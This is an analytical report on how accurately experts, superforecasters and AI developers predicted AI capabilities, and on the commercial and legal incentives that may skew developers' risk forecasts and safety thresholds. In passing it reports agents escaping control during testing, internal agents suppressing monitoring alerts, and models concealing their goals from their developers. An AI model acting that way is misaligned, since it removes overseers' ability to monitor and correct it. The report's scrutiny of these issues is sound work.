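The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most closely related to a dangerous capability. After reading a few dozen respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suggests two causes. Some respondents judged the challenges hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. Developers were not obviously better at predicting cyber abilities. About five weeks after the survey period ended, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had cyber abilities the company had expected to appear later.

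Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, but only 70% did for Cybench. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because everyone who answered a question was judged against the same outcome.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would raise cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and the third forecast accounts for almost two-thirds of the error.

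OpenAI's warnings in early 2025 were more accurate on that question, but OpenAI was predicting its own decision. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts, but a precautionary rating alone doesn't establish that.

### The virology test that AI had already passed

Specialists made a much larger mistake about biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated when AI would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped write it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating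 Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected an AI model to match the top team on the test after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

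Much of this error came from not knowing what AI could already do. SecureBio reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that models had begun to surpass individual experts about a year before it tested them. Someone who has not seen recent results has little chance of predicting the next ones, however much virology they know. The error also mattered by the experts' own judgment. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

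Developers did not publish a date for the same event, so nobody can compare their predictions directly with the experts'. Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings from early 2025 were at least in the right year, and both companies could run biology tests on models the experts had never used.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend line in AI. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

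$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t)\big)$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.7 (invented values). The model then succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can do every 8-hour job. The human times come largely from contractors who had never seen the task before and are slower than someone who knows the code.

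In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though METR thought the pace might have increased in 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The table projects the horizon forward from 50 minutes in February 2025 to September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

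| Doubling time | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend) | 5 hours |
| 4 months (a faster pace since 2024) | 19 hours |
| 3.6 months (the pace reported in November 2026) | 27 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

A forecast based on the long-run trend would have been wrong by a factor of eight. METR's caution about a recent speedup was more useful than its main result. When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so that rate does not show the predicted slowdown.

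These figures are rough. METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer tasks, so part of the difference between the table's last two rows could come from the change of test.

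METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But even a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

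The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a similar trend for hacking. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated a doubling time of eight months or less and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Starting from one hour in mid-2025, an eight-month doubling time would give a little over two hours by April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The tasks were different, so this is only a loose check, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the model was months ahead of trend in cyber ability.

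### Forecasts for 2026

The year isn't over, so final scores for 2026 do not exist yet. Several forecasts already look too low.

| Forecast for 2026 | Who and when | Median | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on the Epoch index | Ajeya Cotra, January | 169 | 174 by November 9 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Ajeya Cotra, January | 24 hours | About a working week |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Expert panel, April–May | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
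| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Expert panel, earlier survey | 14% | Models soon outpaced the forecast |

Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. She published her 2026 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, giving a range of 15 to about 40 hours for the time horizon. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released weeks after her forecast. In a 2026 follow-up on the blog, Cotra, by then working at METR, called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The November result is above her first median forecast and well below her second.

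The panel in the table is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 experts answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, almost the same as the experts did. METR published its figure for Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, and nearly eight months of expected progress had already happened. The programming forecast comes from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in which the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

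These four misses all reflect the same acceleration in general ability, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. But they show that outsiders, including forecasters who had done well in 2025, tended to underestimate progress in 2026.

Extending the trend line on the Epoch index can predict the top score with only a small error. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating both that trend and the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Extending the line from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025 gives 168 a year later, which is too low by six points, or about five months of progress. Extending it from Astra's score in September gives 171.6, which is too low by about two months of progress.

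OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days, so the advance was not limited to one company. But one month of high scores can't establish a new rate of progress. After Mythos Preview, for example, progress on Anthropic's own index slowed.

Trend lines do worse on abilities with less data. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers revisit their forecast of the length of tasks models could do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes.

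### A test that went from 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the organisation ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

None of the surveys above included ARC-AGI-3, and no developer is known to have published a predicted score before the results. A forecaster in March would have had no trend to extrapolate, since every model scored close to zero. The Epoch index could not have helped much either, because it tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks.

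Whether a forecast is scored as correct could depend on the test set-up. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A forecast made in March that a model would pass 90% by the end of the year would have come true by November on the adapted set-up, but not yet on the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but scores on developers' safety tests can also go from near zero to near the maximum within a generation or two of models.

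### Better scores do not always mean more harm

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, but in a different study, most forecasters overestimated how much it would help in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, including models without their biology safeguards.

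| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. Those numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are far below the roughly 20 successes that the median forecast implied for the AI group. Superforecasters were closest, and virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest off.

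How much AI appears to help novices depends heavily on what a study asks them to do. The UK AI Security Institute found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for those who had only the internet. But carrying out the protocol requires skills that a text-based test doesn't measure. So a developer could predict its next model's virology score perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model gives novices a dangerous ability.

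AI research shows a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

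Real-world effects don't always come later than scores suggest. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue doesn't measure harm, but it shows that people were finding the models useful much faster than a group of AI enthusiasts had expected.

Forecasts of catastrophes are the hardest to score. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even a much larger difference would be hard to test. If one person puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the first expects a 97% chance of ten years without an outbreak and the second expects 86%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

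### How much is inside knowledge worth?

One episode gives a rough idea of how much early access to test results helps forecasters. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. OpenAI's staff knew the score before anyone else. Epoch AI found that the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so knowing the score cut the error by about two-thirds.

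Anthropic had a similar advantage with Mythos Preview. It began using the model on February 24, about ten weeks before METR published the model's time horizon on May 8, and could test abilities that outsiders had to guess. On the day the model was announced, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used published benchmark scores to estimate a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than that, so they were a poor check on the estimate.

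Developers can also share what they know. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that conclusion.

All these examples concern a model that already exists, at least in an early version. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts made a year ahead, when a developer knows its training plans but has no model to test. OpenAI presumably knew far more than outsiders about how it was training GPT-6 Astra, yet it recognised the model's possible Critical cyber capabilities only after testing it. A developer can know how much compute it will use and which skills it will train without knowing which dangerous tasks the finished model will be able to complete.

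Access to confidential evidence does not remove the uncertainty either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about whether AI was speeding up the company's research, but both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't use it to improve their estimates.

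Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of developers' and outsiders' forecasts. Such a comparison would need both groups to give probabilities for the same questions on the same day, and someone other than the developer to decide the outcomes. It would also need to separate forecasts made before training from those made after early tests, when the developer's advantage is probably much greater. Outsiders have the better public record, but mainly because they have published numerical forecasts and developers mostly have not.

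The closest thing to a direct comparison is still unresolved. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher defined powerful AI more precisely than Anthropic had and put the chance of it arriving by early 2027, as Anthropic predicted, at around 6%. He credited Anthropic for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. The date is only months away, and the two sides may disagree about the result because they never agreed on what would count as powerful AI.

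## What do developers gain or lose by predicting high or low?

Developers know far more than outsiders about their next models, yet they publish fewer forecasts that anyone can score. Part of the reason may be that a prediction can bring an AI company customers, delays or a lawsuit, whereas a weather service earns the same whether it predicts rain or sunshine.

The Brier score helps to show how such stakes could distort a forecast. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Anyone who cares only about the score should therefore be honest. Suppose instead that a company gives accuracy a weight *w*, gains *b* for each unit of probability it reports (through publicity, for example) and loses *c* for each unit (through delays, for example). The report that suits it best is

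$$q = p + \frac{b-c}{2w}$$

If *b* is 0.1, *c* is 0.3 and *w* is 1 (invented values), a company whose private forecast is 40% will report 30%. If it cares half as much about accuracy, so that *w* is 0.5, it will report 20%. When nobody checks forecasts, *w* is small, and even weak incentives can distort them greatly.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

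Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and complained that other researchers couldn't check its claims without the model. The company did get a lot of press coverage, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July, but that doesn't mean the warning attracted the money. OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but its fear of misuse was exaggerated or at least premature. The staged release probably doesn't explain why misuse stayed rare, because in August two recent graduates published a similar-sized copy they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

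### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger of Mythos Preview?

Anthropic faced the same accusation in 2026, after it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and split Anthropic's claim into two parts, one about finding flaws in software and the other about developing exploits, or turning known flaws into working attacks.

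The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The sceptics had a reasonable basis for their comparison, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

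The case is much weaker for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they were also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, 3.6 times the spending would explain the whole May increase even if the models had not improved.

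Results varied by program. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, but its reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, contained only one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he already had. Curl was a hard test, though, because those tools had probably found most of the easier flaws.

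Anthropic had described a leap in both skills, so it may have overstated the improvement in finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access would probably force defenders to patch software much faster. But a company can publicise a real danger partly because the publicity is useful.

### Do warnings bring in money and favourable rules?

Anthropic grew rapidly while issuing these warnings. Fortune (2026) put its valuation at $183 billion in December 2025 and its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026. By June, it was one of three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion. But Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited its lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Useful models would have attracted those customers even without the warnings.

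The warnings may still help to sell the models. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) says that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts businesses by emphasising safety. Buyers may also reason that a model that can break into a browser must be good at programming. Anthropic therefore has a motive to predict high, but this isn't evidence that the motive changed any prediction.

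Anthropic openly wants more regulation. In its scaling policy, it argues that outside bodies should decide which developers must show that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Warnings about future models support that case. Some critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that would crush smaller rivals. Anthropic's policy is some evidence against this, because in it the company asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But the policy doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists want in practice.

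A high prediction can also protect a company from blame. If an attack happens, the company can point to its warning, and if nothing happens, it can credit its safeguards. This would give companies a reason to prefer vague warnings to forecasts with a date. Developers' public statements fit that pattern, but they could also be vague because the developers are uncertain.

### What Anthropic told investors

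Anthropic could have used its share offering documents, which became public on October 26, 2026, to advertise danger if that helped sell shares. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%. The proportion for SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, was at most 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings.

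Several of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern models it has yet to build. The company warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that its models contribute to its own research. It also warned that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop, validate and deploy safety measures. Anthropic added that models had become better at concealing their goals and behaviour, so its ability to measure how well their goals match its own "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

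These warnings are about forecasting itself, and they come from a company with an unusual amount of inside information. But they give almost no information as predictions, because each says only that something could happen, without a probability or a date. US law makes companies liable for leaving important risks out of a share offering, so their lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Companies also have reason to avoid numbers, because the legal protection for their forecasts doesn't cover a first share offering.

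Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was more specific outside the filing. According to Ortutay, he warned in September that within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. He has also put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic described such dangers in general terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to believe vivid warnings attract shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors.

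Anthropic's scaling policy treats the ability to automate AI research as a danger that calls for much stronger safeguards. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Anthropic therefore has a reason to tell investors that the ability is coming soon and a reason to tell regulators that it hasn't arrived. No contradictory statements have come to light, but they would be easy to detect if Anthropic gave both audiences a forecast with a date.

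Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company with too little capacity has to turn customers away, and one with too much pays for idle machines. A business forecast like this one therefore has a large *w*, whereas nobody fines a company for getting a capability forecast wrong.

### What a high prediction costs

A developer that predicts a dangerous capability has to pay for safeguards and may have to hold back a finished model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In 2024, one of its employees worried that people would skew their estimates if a high estimate could trigger a pause.

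OpenAI's framework makes it especially burdensome to predict that a model will reach Critical in any area. If a model does, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. An employee who forecasts a Critical model is therefore telling the company to specify those demanding safeguards soon or prepare to stop. Managers might well prefer to wait for the test results. OpenAI issued no public warning about Critical before August 2026, but there is no evidence that it suppressed an internal one.

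Competition gives developers more to lose by predicting high. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. When it dropped that promise in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

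The strength of this argument depends on how the risks from different companies combine. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one badly protected model, so if one company pauses, the attacker can go to another and the risk hardly changes. But the risks of accidents inside the companies add up. If each developer has a 3% chance of causing a disaster with its own model (an invented figure), a pause by one cuts the total from about 9% to about 6%, even if the others continue. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore stronger for misuse than for a model that acts dangerously inside its own company. Even for misuse, it fails when one company is far ahead, which is why Anthropic retained a promise to delay in that case.

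Dropping the promise could make Anthropic's forecasts more honest. Staff had a strong reason to estimate low when a high estimate meant stopping work even if rivals continued, and that reason is now weaker. GovAI thinks admitting such constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but it fears that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose the same risk, which gives it a new reason to predict that rivals' models will soon catch up. To limit this, the policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

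OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025. According to Fortune, it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Under the exception, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards only if a rival has released a comparable model and other strict conditions are met. Still, a company that expects a less careful rival to release first has less reason to invest early in safeguards it may later relax. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has used the exception.

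### A forecast as evidence in court

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He said the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

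These are the state's claims, and OpenAI has not yet had the chance to answer them in court. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified. He also cited the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

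Some of OpenAI's publications have become evidence against it. Bonta noted that the company reported in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and that a month later it found more capable models harder to supervise. In a lawsuit over harm to ordinary ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General had already accused the company of ignoring and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

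A written probability could be even more useful to the other side. In 1947, American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A forecaster can use the same comparison to decide when precautions are worthwhile. Suppose an internal memo gives a 5% chance that test agents will attack another company and cause $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so if better isolation would have cost $1 million, the memo shows that the company should have paid for it. A memo that gave a 0.5% chance, with good reasons, would help the defence. California's case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, so it may not depend on this calculation, but foreseeability matters to its argument too.

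Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if a court counted every misled user separately. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

A developer that makes no forecast may be no safer legally than one that does. California objects both to OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs and to the gap between what it knew and what it published. A company that writes down a risk, reduces it and tells the public has a better defence than one that avoids the subject. Lawyers may still advise staff to write less, which may lead developers to withhold capability forecasts, but no document or witness has shown that this has happened.

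### Who signs off on a prediction

The people who know a model best don't make the final decision about its risk:

| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's safeguard decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the analysis | Internal experts draft the report; colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it |
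| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

At both companies, the executives who accept or reject the safety assessment are also responsible for sales and launch dates. They have the authority to stop a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a specialist who predicts a capability that would reduce sales or delay a launch has to persuade these same executives. At Anthropic, staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and many of them see the full Risk Report. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

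Outside reviewers could provide a check, but Anthropic's policy requires a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Trust can also ask for a review. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation, which still allows a good deal of dependence.

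Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review of the February 2026 report and could veto the review's publication. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review included criticism of Anthropic's evidence. This is good evidence that METR could publish serious criticism, but it doesn't prove that the veto power had no effect, since a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid a veto.

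METR acknowledged such pressures in its separate *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the report, but any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with bad results would have the most reason to withdraw.

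### Expensive decisions and moving thresholds

Conduct reveals more about what a company believes than its warnings do, if the conduct is expensive. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company sincerely fears its model and that it merely wants publicity. If sincere companies issue a warning 90% of the time and publicity-seekers 70%, a warning raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 56%. If sincere companies restrict a valuable model 80% of the time and publicity-seekers only 20%, a restriction raises it to 80%. (All these percentages are invented.)

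By that standard, the decision to restrict Mythos Preview is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model when no rule required it to. But the restriction also brought publicity and closer ties with large software companies. A shortage of computing power might also have made a small release convenient, though nothing in the filing connects Anthropic's admission about compute to this decision.

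OpenAI also lost time by pausing Astra, but this is weaker evidence of voluntary caution because its framework required stronger protections for a Critical model and the public was watching closely after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still announced the finding within a day of reaching it, before it had confirmed that the model was Critical. It said it did so to be transparent with the public and security researchers.

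Anthropic's August Risk Report, released two months before the company's share offering became public, contained bad news that Anthropic could have played down. ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low", and that it raised one of them after discovering a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months.

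The rules themselves tell a less flattering story, because companies often changed them when a model was close to triggering them:

| Change | Timing | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: autonomous replication no longer triggers Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards automatically | The same year, staff gave a model a 30% chance of passing the alarm level within three months | The abilities it had first considered would not require ASL-3 |
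| March 2025: Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for each safety level one level ahead | Seven weeks before its first ASL-3 release | Capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before that release | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse, and few employees could steal a model |
| May 2026: Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel weapons | Seven weeks after conceding that Mythos Preview met a literal reading | The new wording better fits the danger |

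Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it was also revising its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The timing fits two explanations. A company might loosen a rule to avoid the consequences of triggering it, or it might notice that the rule is badly written only when it has to apply it to a real model. Anthropic's reasons are plausible in each case. Its exclusion of insiders, for example, makes sense if the main danger is that thousands of users will get past the filters.

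The direction of the changes gives some support to the less charitable explanation. The 2024 and 2025 changes in the table all made Anthropic's obligations easier to meet. But the company also added demands, including a threshold for AI research in 2024 and, in April 2026, the Trust's power to request outside reviews. It published its reasons, and before replacing the old wording on weapons, it admitted that Mythos Preview met it. A company trying to hide a crossing would be unlikely to have done that. However, Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold without ever giving a final verdict.

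The evidence supports the claims that commercial pressure exists, which Anthropic admits, and that rules have tended to loosen as models approached them. It doesn't establish that anyone changed a forecast or a threshold to keep selling. Proving that would require internal messages from the time of the decision. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, so its lawsuit may give outsiders their first chance to read some.
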